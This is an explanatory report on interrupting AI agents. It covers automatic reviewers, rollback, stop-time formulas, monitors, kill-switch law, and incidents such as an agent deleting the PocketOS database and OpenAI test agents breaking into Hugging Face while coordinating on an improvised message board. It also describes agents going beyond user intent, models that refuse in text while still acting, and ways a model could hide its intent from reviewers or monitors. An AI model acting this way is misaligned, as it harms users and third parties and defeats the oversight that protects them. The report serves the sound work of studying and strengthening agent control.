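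In the earlier account, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions from its employees' work and let through 17% of the dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions by going beyond what users wanted. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

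In the experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that people had approved, and people stopped 6 that it had allowed. Having both check every command would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. The reviewers in this comparison were tired or inattentive, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

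Even the 0.4% error rate on harmless actions matters for an overnight job, because a run of 2,000 actions would have about eight wrongly blocked. After a block, the agent normally tries another approach and continues. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the harness stops and prompts a person, or ends the process if it is running without a screen to show the prompt.

OpenAI's version lets Codex act freely inside a sandbox, which the harness seals off from everything else. A reviewing agent decides on requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. The reviewer also refused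 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent did more than it should. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

Cursor, whose agent deleted the PocketOS database, also has a reviewer. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. Some corporate customers had previously seen around 40% of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak give no error rate, so these figures don't show how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses.

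All of these numbers come from companies that sell the agents and profit when they run longer without interruption. The numbers also cover different sets of actions, so Anthropic's 89% and OpenAI's 90.3% are not a basis for ranking the two products. Taken together, the numbers do support having an automatic reviewer handle routine requests and a person review the few that could do permanent damage, provided that the agent has no way to take those damaging actions without review.

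### Making agents prefer actions they can undo

Before language-model agents, researchers tried to build the preference into the agent itself. They worked with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it closed off possibilities. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which compares the current state of the world, s, with the state b that would have come about if the agent had done nothing:

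penalty = (1/N) Σ max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x))

The sum runs over all N possible states x, and R is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another. If the agent pushes a box into a corner and can't pull it out, every state with the box elsewhere becomes unreachable and the penalty rises. But the penalty stays small if the agent pushes the box along a wall and can push it back.

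Alexander Turner and colleagues followed with attainable utility preservation. It replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be chosen at random, and asks how much an action a changes the agent's ability to achieve each of them, compared with doing nothing:

penalty = Σ |Q(a) − Q(nothing)|

Here Q is how well the agent could do at one of those goals afterwards. The vertical bars mean that a gain in ability counts as much as a loss. If an agent found a token for an entire cloud account, it could achieve many more goals than before, and this method would penalise it for that. Relative reachability would not, since it counts only lost possibilities.

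Researchers tested both ideas mainly in small simulated worlds, where a program can estimate which states the agent could still reach. Nobody can list the possible states of a company's storage account, and it's unclear which auxiliary goals would protect the company's old accounting records. In most recent work, researchers try to give the agent better ways to undo its actions rather than change its preferences.

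*Revisable by Design* (2026) explains why this is only partly possible. It separates what an agent has read and concluded, which the harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from what the agent has changed in the world, which may not be recoverable. A rollback has to cover both. If the harness restores only the files, the agent will believe it has done work that no longer exists.

*AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's text and its working environment to the same checkpoint, and keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) does much the same. In its tests on tasks that involve files, the harness removed the files that an abandoned attempt had created and restored the ones it had changed. Neither system can recall a sent email. This is an old limit in computing, known as the output commit problem. A system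 can restore its own earlier state, but not that of the people and machines that have already received its output.

Rewinding can add to the harm. Suppose an agent pays a supplier, and the harness then restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent now has no record of paying, so it pays again. Payment systems often catch such repeats by recognising identical requests, but *ACRFence* (2026) found that agents write their requests differently after a restore, so the repeats get past the check. It proposes recording every irreversible action outside the checkpoint and having another model compare each new request with that record.

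*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information from one task to the next, calls rollback the rarest capability it looked for, and undoing outside effects rarer still. Most of the systems don't record which actions followed from which piece of stored information. If such an agent had wrongly noted in March that "old-reports" was safe to delete, and someone discovered the mistake in June, its records wouldn't show which deletions to reverse.

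## Comparing the time a stop takes with the speed of the agent

Whether a stop takes effect before the commit point depends on two lengths of time, both of which start at the first visible sign of trouble. The warning time ends at the first harm that cannot be undone, and the stop time ends when the agent's actions no longer take effect. The stop prevents the harm if the stop time is shorter than the warning time.

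### The four parts of stop time

Suppose the engineer is still awake, with the agent's log open on her phone, when the agent starts to delete the company's old accounts. She takes 30 seconds to notice the folder's name in the log and a minute to decide to end the job. Sending the stop takes another 20 seconds, because she has to open the control page and log in. The harness then takes 10 seconds to halt the deletion, so her stop time is two minutes.

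People can notice a mistake quickly when watching for one. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people watched a robot and told it to stop when it went wrong. At its first error, they took an average of 4.7 or 5.5 seconds from the start of the robot's action, depending on what its eyes displayed, and the slowest person took 12.7 seconds. Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for software agents. A log is probably harder to follow than a robot's movements, so five seconds is optimistic for the engineer.

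People who are not watching the agent take much longer to react. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex. The median wait before a developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, but one wait in ten was longer than 20.6 minutes. These waits include reading the agent's answer and typing a reply, and usually nothing was wrong, so they aren't reaction times, but they do suggest how often a developer's attention is elsewhere.

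Deciding takes time partly because stopping at the first sign of trouble is often unnecessary. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents working on websites and in desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. The share ranged from 33% to 66% across the four agents. Duan and colleagues recommend letting an agent continue when it is likely to recover. That makes sense when the agent has typed text into the wrong box, but not when it has deleted the only copy of a file, because no later step can restore it. Waiting to see whether the agent recovers also lengthens the stop time.

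A program can keep running after the system has confirmed the stop. *Nexus* (2026) tested this with a program that wrote a record at each of twelve stages and was cancelled after the third. When the program checked for a cancellation before each write, it wrote nothing more. Without that check, it completed all twelve stages, and eight or nine of the writes came after the system had responded to the cancellation. These stages were short, so the program finished about two seconds after the response, but a long bulk deletion could run much longer.

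### How much an agent does in the meantime

If an agent performs r actions a minute and the stop time is L minutes, the number of actions it completes before the stop takes effect is

N = r × L

With k agents working at the same rate, it is k × r × L.

The agents in the study by Zhu and colleagues averaged 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes per request, or about 2.5 calls a minute. Slow commands lower that rate, since the 4% of calls that lasted more than a minute took up 85% of total tool time. Typically, the model wrote for about five seconds and the tool then ran for a tenth of a second. An agent doing quick work, such as deleting files one at a time, could therefore act about 12 times a minute and complete about 24 actions during the engineer's two minutes, compared with five at the average rate. The number of actions alone doesn't measure harm, because one action can delete a single file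 or a whole folder.

Many runs are too short for anyone to stop. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers and timed each turn, the stretch of work between one user message and the next. Claude Code's median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and 90% ended within a minute and a half, before a two-minute stop could take effect. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes, but those turns most resemble the engineer's overnight job.

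Agents can also work much faster than these developers' agents did. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic investigated, attackers used Claude to make thousands of requests, often several per second at the peak. At three requests per second, an agent makes 360 in two minutes.

Running agents in parallel multiplies the rate at which they act. Cursor ran a large group of agents for a week to build a web browser, with about 2,000 running at once at the peak, according to an interview by the software developer Simon Willison. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agents made 10 million tool calls and needed no human intervention once they had started. They averaged about 16 calls a second, so a stop that took two minutes to work would have let through roughly 2,000 more calls. Those calls would have done little damage because the browser was an experiment that Cursor didn't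 intend outsiders to use, but the same number of calls to a live customer database could do a great deal.

The multiplication assumes that one command stops every agent at the same moment. If the engineer had to stop 20 agents one by one, at ten seconds each, the last would run more than three minutes longer than the first. Supervising many agents also leaves her less attention for each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that when reviewers have more work than they can handle, the system slow down, pause the less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The first two measures reduce the number of actions without requiring anyone to react faster.

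Another way to limit the damage is to cap the number of actions an agent can take. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) compares credentials that expire after a fixed time with credentials that expire after a fixed number of operations, n. With a time limit, a faster agent can carry out more operations after someone withdraws its permission. With an operation limit, it can carry out at most n, however fast it works. The cap applies to each credential, so 20 agents with their own credentials could still carry out 20n operations. A low cap also makes the agent renew its permission often, which slows down legitimate work.

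### The chance that a stop comes in time

Warning times vary from case to case. The simplest assumption is that harm is equally likely to come in any given minute, however long the signs of trouble have already been visible. The warning time then follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is m, the chance that it is longer than some time t is exp(−t/m). A stop that always takes a time L therefore succeeds in a share of cases equal to

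P(warning time > L) = exp(−L/m)

If the average warning is ten minutes and a stop takes two, the stop succeeds in exp(−0.2), or 82%, of cases. PocketOS's founder said that the deletion of his database took nine seconds. If that were the average warning, a 60-second stop would succeed in about 0.1% of cases and a ten-second stop in about a third. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and agents, uses PocketOS to illustrate "no timely intervention", a category that covers 60 of its 695 cases.

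A faster agent also gives less warning. If the sign of trouble comes on average a actions before the harm, then m = a/r, and the share becomes

exp(−rL/a)

At 12 actions a minute, an average warning of ten minutes corresponds to 120 actions. If a new model works twice as fast and makes the same mistakes in the same order, the average warning falls to five minutes. The share of timely stops then falls from 0.82 to 0.67, even though the people and the kill switch take no longer than before.

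Real stop times vary too, and putting their average into the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose half of all stops take one minute, because the operator is at her desk, and half take 30, because she is at lunch. With an average warning of ten minutes, the shares are 0.90 and 0.05, which average to 0.48. Using the mean stop time of 15.5 minutes would give only 0.21. A company should therefore record how long each test of its kill switch took, calculate the share for each time, and average the results.

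### Looking in from time to time

Few people watch an agent constantly. Eleven of the 16 developers in *ParallelPilot* (2026) said they missed changes in their agents' status when they ran several at once. Other developers interviewed for the project described scanning several windows and periodically finding that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

Suppose that someone looks every P minutes and needs a further L minutes to recognise the trouble, decide, and make the stop take effect. The first sign is equally likely to appear at any point between two looks, so it waits for a time u between 0 and P before anyone sees it. The stop succeeds if the warning time is longer than u + L. Averaging over all values of u gives

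share = (1/P) ∫₀ᴾ exp(−(u + L)/m) du = (m/P)(1 − exp(−P/m)) exp(−L/m)

With checks every 30 minutes, an average warning of ten minutes and a further delay of two minutes, the share is 0.26, compared with 0.82 under constant watching. Cutting the delay to one minute would raise the share only to 0.29, while checking every 15 minutes would raise it to 0.42. A company in this position would gain more from checking more often than from a faster switch.

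Now suppose the harness holds each irreversible action for ten minutes. If the request for the action is the first visible sign of trouble, the warning time is exactly ten minutes. Someone who watches constantly and needs two minutes to respond will almost always be in time. Someone who looks every 30 minutes and needs the same two minutes succeeds only if she looks within the first eight minutes of the hold, which has a probability of 8/30, or 0.27. The table compares this hold with a warning time that varies but also averages ten minutes, and it assumes the two-minute response delay throughout.

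| How often someone looks | Warning varies, average ten minutes | Fixed ten-minute hold |
|---|---|---|
| Constantly | 0.82 | Nearly 1 |
| Every 5 minutes | 0.64 | Nearly 1 |
| Every 10 minutes | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Every 30 minutes | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Once in 14 hours | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The hold removes very short warnings, which matters most to people who check often. If an action would otherwise give nine seconds' warning, the hold helps even people who check every 30 minutes, because without it they would stop practically none of these actions in time. The hold helps more if signs of trouble appear before the agent requests the action. If those signs appear ten minutes ahead on average and the hold adds ten more minutes, the share of actions stopped in time with a check every 30 minutes rises to 0.56.

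To catch every such action, a hold must last at least as long as the time between checks plus the further delay, a total of 32 minutes here. If the engineer leaves at six and next checks at eight in the morning, the hold must last more than 14 hours. An approval request is in effect a hold that ends only when somebody answers. In tests for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), four of five harnesses waited for an answer with no time limit. If someone checks every 30 minutes, each request would delay the agent by 15 minutes on average.

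All of these shares hold only if every harmful course of action shows a visible sign and a person who looks will recognise it. If only half of them show one, every figure in the table falls by half. The deletion of the old accounts might well show no sign.

### When harm builds up steadily

The formulas also assume that the harm comes at a single moment, as when an agent deletes a whole database or publishes customer data. If an agent deletes a folder file by file, a late stop still saves whatever is left. Suppose that the files are equally valuable, the first deletion is the first sign of trouble, and the agent would need T minutes to finish. A stop after L minutes then saves

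1 − L/T

of the folder. At 12 files a minute, a folder of 1,200 files takes 100 minutes. A two-minute stop saves 98% of it. With a look every 30 minutes and a further delay of two, the average stop time is 15 + 2 = 17 minutes, so on average 83% of the folder survives. Had the agent deleted the folder in one action, somebody looking that rarely would usually have lost all of it.

Making an agent work in small steps is therefore safer than letting it issue one bulk command, even if the total work is the same. Harm that accumulates steadily can still be ruinous if it accumulates fast enough, as happened to one financial firm in 2012.

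### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, an automated trading system at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes. The system did not use AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described what happened in an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An old function on that server no longer tracked how much of each customer's order it had filled, so it kept trading. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 trades a second. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting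 the system after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million, though the real loss also depended on what Knight later got for the shares.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error. The market opened at 9:30, so the warning time was about an hour and a half. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read such messages, and nobody acted on them. Measured from the first email, the stop time was about two and a quarter hours.

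Senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened, so they spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do. The account held positions from several sources, and staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones had come from. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started running the old function too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that its engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but no program enforced it, and the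 firm's unwanted positions grew to more than $6 billion.

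## Noticing trouble and deciding to stop

Before a kill switch can prevent any harm, somebody has to notice the trouble and decide to stop the system. These two steps correspond to the first two terms in the formula for s, the share of harm that a kill switch prevents. A faster switch would not have helped Knight Capital's staff notice the warnings or work out what was wrong.

### Watching instead of approving

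In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, experienced Claude Code users turned approval off more often than newer users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That would be good supervision if people interrupted at the right moments, but the study gives little evidence that they did. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but this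 doesn't appear among the common causes.

An interruption rate also leaves out the turns that somebody should have interrupted but didn't. A user who interrupts 9% of turns could still miss the one in which the agent deletes a database. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats the rise among customers as a sign of active monitoring and the fall among staff as a sign of progress. Both may be right, but if so, a company can't use the number of interruptions to judge whether its people are supervising well.

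These habits have probably changed, because Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, and a classifier now handles many of the requests that new users previously answered themselves.

The agent can also stop itself. Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 12% of its stops were requests for missing credentials or access. The PocketOS agent should have made such a request instead of looking for a token. People can easily notice a question because it arrives as a message and the agent waits for an answer. But an agent asks only when it recognises a reason for doubt, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

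### Why watchers miss trouble

Trouble is rare, so a person monitoring an agent mostly sees harmless actions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 2,000 actions overnight would take about 16 irreversible ones, most of them probably harmless, such as sending an email to a customer. Someone reading the log would have to find those 16 and then pick out the harmful one. They would also have had little practice, since few earlier nights would have contained anything worth finding.

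Success then makes the engineer less careful. Suppose she has run her agent on 100 nights without trouble. If the true chance of trouble were 3% a night, a run of 100 good nights would still happen about one time in 20 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048), so her experience can't rule out a risk of that size. She also counts only the trouble she knows about. If the agent deleted an archive in the first week and nobody has needed it since, she treats that night as a success.

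An agent's messages can be falsely reassuring. According to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), several models refused a malicious request in writing, then began to inspect files or change things later in the same run. The refusal was only text, so the harness kept prompting the model for the next step. Anyone who read the messages but not the tool calls would have thought the model had not acted on the request. Some monitors also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this is becoming a weaker signal.

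Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look reasonable. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer records, reads emails that contain personal details, saves what it needs to a working file and emails the result. Somebody approving one step at a time would probably agree to all of them. But the email contains the raw customer data as well as the summary, so the agent has leaked it.

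### An automatic early warning

Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that records, after each step of a run, the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can still be undone. Fixed rules convert each combination into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, reading sensitive data puts an agent at "mild", and reading passwords puts it at "elevated". Irreversibly sending either over a network counts as a violation. No later step can lower that level, because a leak can't be undone.

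The monitor treats the run as a Markov chain, which means that the chance of reaching each level at the next step depends only on the current level. The researchers estimated these chances from 285 recorded runs. An agent at "mild" had a 13% chance of committing a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying where it was and a 13% chance of rising to "elevated". From there the chance of a violation was 7% per step. The chance that an agent at "mild" commits a violation within two steps is therefore

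0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.24

Repeating the calculation gives 46% within five steps. The monitor raises an alarm when this probability passes a set threshold.

The risk of a violation depended heavily on the kind of task. In communication tasks, such as writing to clients, an agent at "mild" had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every level. The monitor therefore uses separate probabilities for each kind of task.

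Dhodapkar and Pishori tested it on 72 further runs, of which 38 ended in a violation. The table compares it with simpler monitors, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Monitor | Violations caught, of 38 | Harmless runs flagged, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 36 | 4 |
| Language model judging each step alone | 20 | 13 |
| Language model that also sees the last three steps | 22 | 16 |
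| Fixed rule that flags risky tools | 17 | 19 |

SafetyDrift raised its alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. Showing the language model more of the run made it rate all runs as more suspicious, including harmless ones.

The comparison makes SafetyDrift look better than it is, because the monitor had information about the kind of task, which was almost enough to predict violations. Across all 357 runs, every communication run and 80% of the data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of the others. A rule that flagged every run of those two kinds, without looking at any actions, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 harmless runs (12%), about the same rates as SafetyDrift's. The test therefore doesn't show that the monitor can distinguish a dangerous communication run from a harmless one.

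The labels are another reason for doubt, because the researchers based them on which tool the agent used, not on what it sent. They counted an email sent after the agent had read sensitive data as a violation even if the agent had removed that data first. All the tasks were simulated, with Claude Sonnet as the model. The paper's claim that every unsupervised agent eventually commits a violation follows from the structure of its mathematical model, since any event with some chance of happening at each step will happen if the run never ends. Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that real runs do end.

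Even a perfect alarm of this kind would leave little time. At 12 actions a minute, 3.7 steps take about 18 seconds, and at the average rate of 2.5 a minute, they take about a minute and a half. The engineer's two-minute stop would be too late in both cases. To be useful, the alarm has to pause the harness directly and let a person decide whether to resume.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Most alarms would be false in ordinary use. More than half of the runs in the SafetyDrift test ended in a violation, but suppose only one in 100 did. Out of 1,000 runs, a monitor with the same error rates would catch nine or ten harmful runs and flag about 117 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 13 would be genuine.

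Whether to stop an agent on such an alarm depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that harm is coming, H the size of that harm, f the share of it that a stop would still prevent, and C the cost of a needless stop. A stop saves fH if harm is coming and wastes C if it isn't, so it is worthwhile when

pfH > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + fH)

Suppose a needless stop costs $500 in lost work and the harm would cost $50,000. If a stop would prevent all of the harm, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above about 1%. If the engineer looks only every 30 minutes, f falls to 0.26 under the earlier timing assumptions, and the threshold rises to about 4%. Only one alarm in 13 is real, but that chance of nearly 8% is above both thresholds, so she should stop the agent at every alarm.

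Few people would keep that up. After a dozen false alarms she would probably start to dismiss them, much as people tire of approval requests. Making needless stops cheaper works better than telling her to be vigilant. If the harness can pause and later resume exactly where it left off, C might fall to $50 and the threshold to about 0.1%.

A cheap pause also lets her investigate without the agent running in the meantime. Investigating first may seem prudent, but it can cost more than a needless stop. With an average warning of ten minutes and a stop that takes two, f is 0.82. If she first spends ten minutes reading the log, f falls to 0.30. When the chance of harm is 5%, those ten minutes cost an average of

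0.05 × (0.82 − 0.30) × $50,000 = $1,300

Nobody knows p exactly, and the other quantities are easy to misjudge too. A company may leave harm to outsiders out of H. C should include any damage the stop itself does. The person deciding may also weigh the two sides unequally, because her colleagues will see a needless stop and know who ordered it, but if she prevents harm, there may be no evidence that she did.

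People sometimes fail to stop something dangerous even when they would lose nothing by doing so. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Such inaction is unusual. In research Perez cites, at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. But the danger at the station was obvious, and anyone there was allowed to press the button. A strange entry in an agent's log is a much less clear sign of danger, so a company would do well to name one person who has to act on it.

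### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, with some safeguards switched off, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on what its staff noticed and what they did about it.

| Date | What happened or came to light | Response |
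|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert about an internal service that had failed the night before, followed by evidence that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about | It resumed the hacking tests |
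| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown intruder had been in its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI investigated |
| 20 July | Evidence that OpenAI's agents were the intruders | OpenAI stopped the tests and began containment |

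The warning time was 14 days and the stop time was 23 days, both counted from the alert on 27 June. Around 26 May, an internal team had already seen an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI had more than six weeks' warning if the count starts then.

Monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and staff correctly traced it to a test of hacking skill but decided to let the test run. One likely reason is that such a test is meant to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was going well. Knowledge was also scattered across the company. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still didn't know about the agents' improvised message board or grasp why it mattered, although another team had seen it in May.

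Pausing a test for a day wastes some computing and staff time. An attack on another company would do so much more damage that even a small chance of one would have justified a pause in June. The same reasoning applied to the restart on 7 July, when the estimated chance of an attack should have been higher because staff had just learned that agents in these tests could take over an internal service. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

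OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for the most serious alerts, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the uncertainty on 27 June would have been a reason to stop. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. It calculates that its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, an alert had reached staff two weeks before it, so the duty to pause may matter more than the better monitoring.

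The agents lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products, so the incident doesn't show how often those products would do the same. Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

For several days, neither company had both the knowledge and the means to stop the agents at their source. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and ended it on its own systems, but didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI could have shut the agents down, but didn't know what they had done. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, list what somebody has to find out before ordering a stop: where the incident comes from, the least disruptive way to end it, who controls that method, and how to check that it worked. The two companies didn't even know where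 the incident came from until they compared what they knew on 20 July.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez, a law professor, tried to measure how often people stop AI systems that are doing harm. He took 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. For each report, two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance and decided the hard cases himself. After he removed incidents in which AI played only a minor part, 1,213 remained.

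Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases, or about 80%. In the other 241, the most common stop was a company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product (76 cases). Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41, and a platform or cloud provider cut off the system in 34 cases. A technical stop inside the system, which is what most people mean by a kill switch, accounted for 32.

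In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a means of stopping the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle. The technology existed in 506 of those, but nobody had the authority to order a stop, and in the remaining 126 the technology was missing. The pattern reverses for systems that act on their own.

| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Authority missing | Technology missing |
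|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces an output for people to use | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Acts over many steps with little supervision | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

Perez's broad conclusion that the obstacle to stopping AI is mostly legal therefore doesn't apply to agents. The numbers for agents are also small, and most of the systems in the bottom row are very different from the engineer's. Of the 30 that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots, and only six were software agents.

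The 80% is not a failure rate for kill switches, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a case where somebody stopped an agent in time will probably never enter it. Perez also didn't count withdrawals made after the harm was complete. When a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one colliding with a small child, he recorded no stop. Many of the incidents involve deepfakes or false information, where there may be no long-running job to interrupt.

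Some of the classifications are also shaky. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, so the models sometimes made the same mistake. No measure of agreement exists for the split between missing authority and missing technology. That split also depends on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, because he judged that the main thing missing was a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders.

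### Who must be able to stop a system

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and only seven contained a binding requirement to stop anything. Three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system while it is running.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider must build this in, and the organisation that uses the system appoints the people who may press the button. The Act gives no public authority the power to press it. The Act doesn't specify what a safe state is or what evidence justifies a stop.

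The duty covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, so the engineer's storage cleanup would probably fall outside it. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the law firm VdA.

South Korea lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnam requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident with technical measures, which can include suspending the system. Its government agencies can also order a suspension. Perez considers Vietnam's the most complete national law on the subject, but found that none of the 40 documents fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to keep, or when the system may start again.

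The United States has no federal law of this kind, so its government used export controls when it wanted to restrict an AI system in June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Global access did not return until 1 July.

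On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch", according to its announcement. This wording suggests that the order promotes work on a kill switch but doesn't immediately require one. In early October, Perez wrote that state AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose things but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system.

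The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and developers who defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It was still in committee at the end of November, though Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and President Trump has threatened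 to veto their bills, although AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that incident. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, while the break-in began in a test and mainly involved a model OpenAI had never released. The bill's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would also have been a problem. If OpenAI had taken all 15 days after the alert of 27 June, it would have reported the incident on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

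## Making a stop halt everything the agent has set in motion

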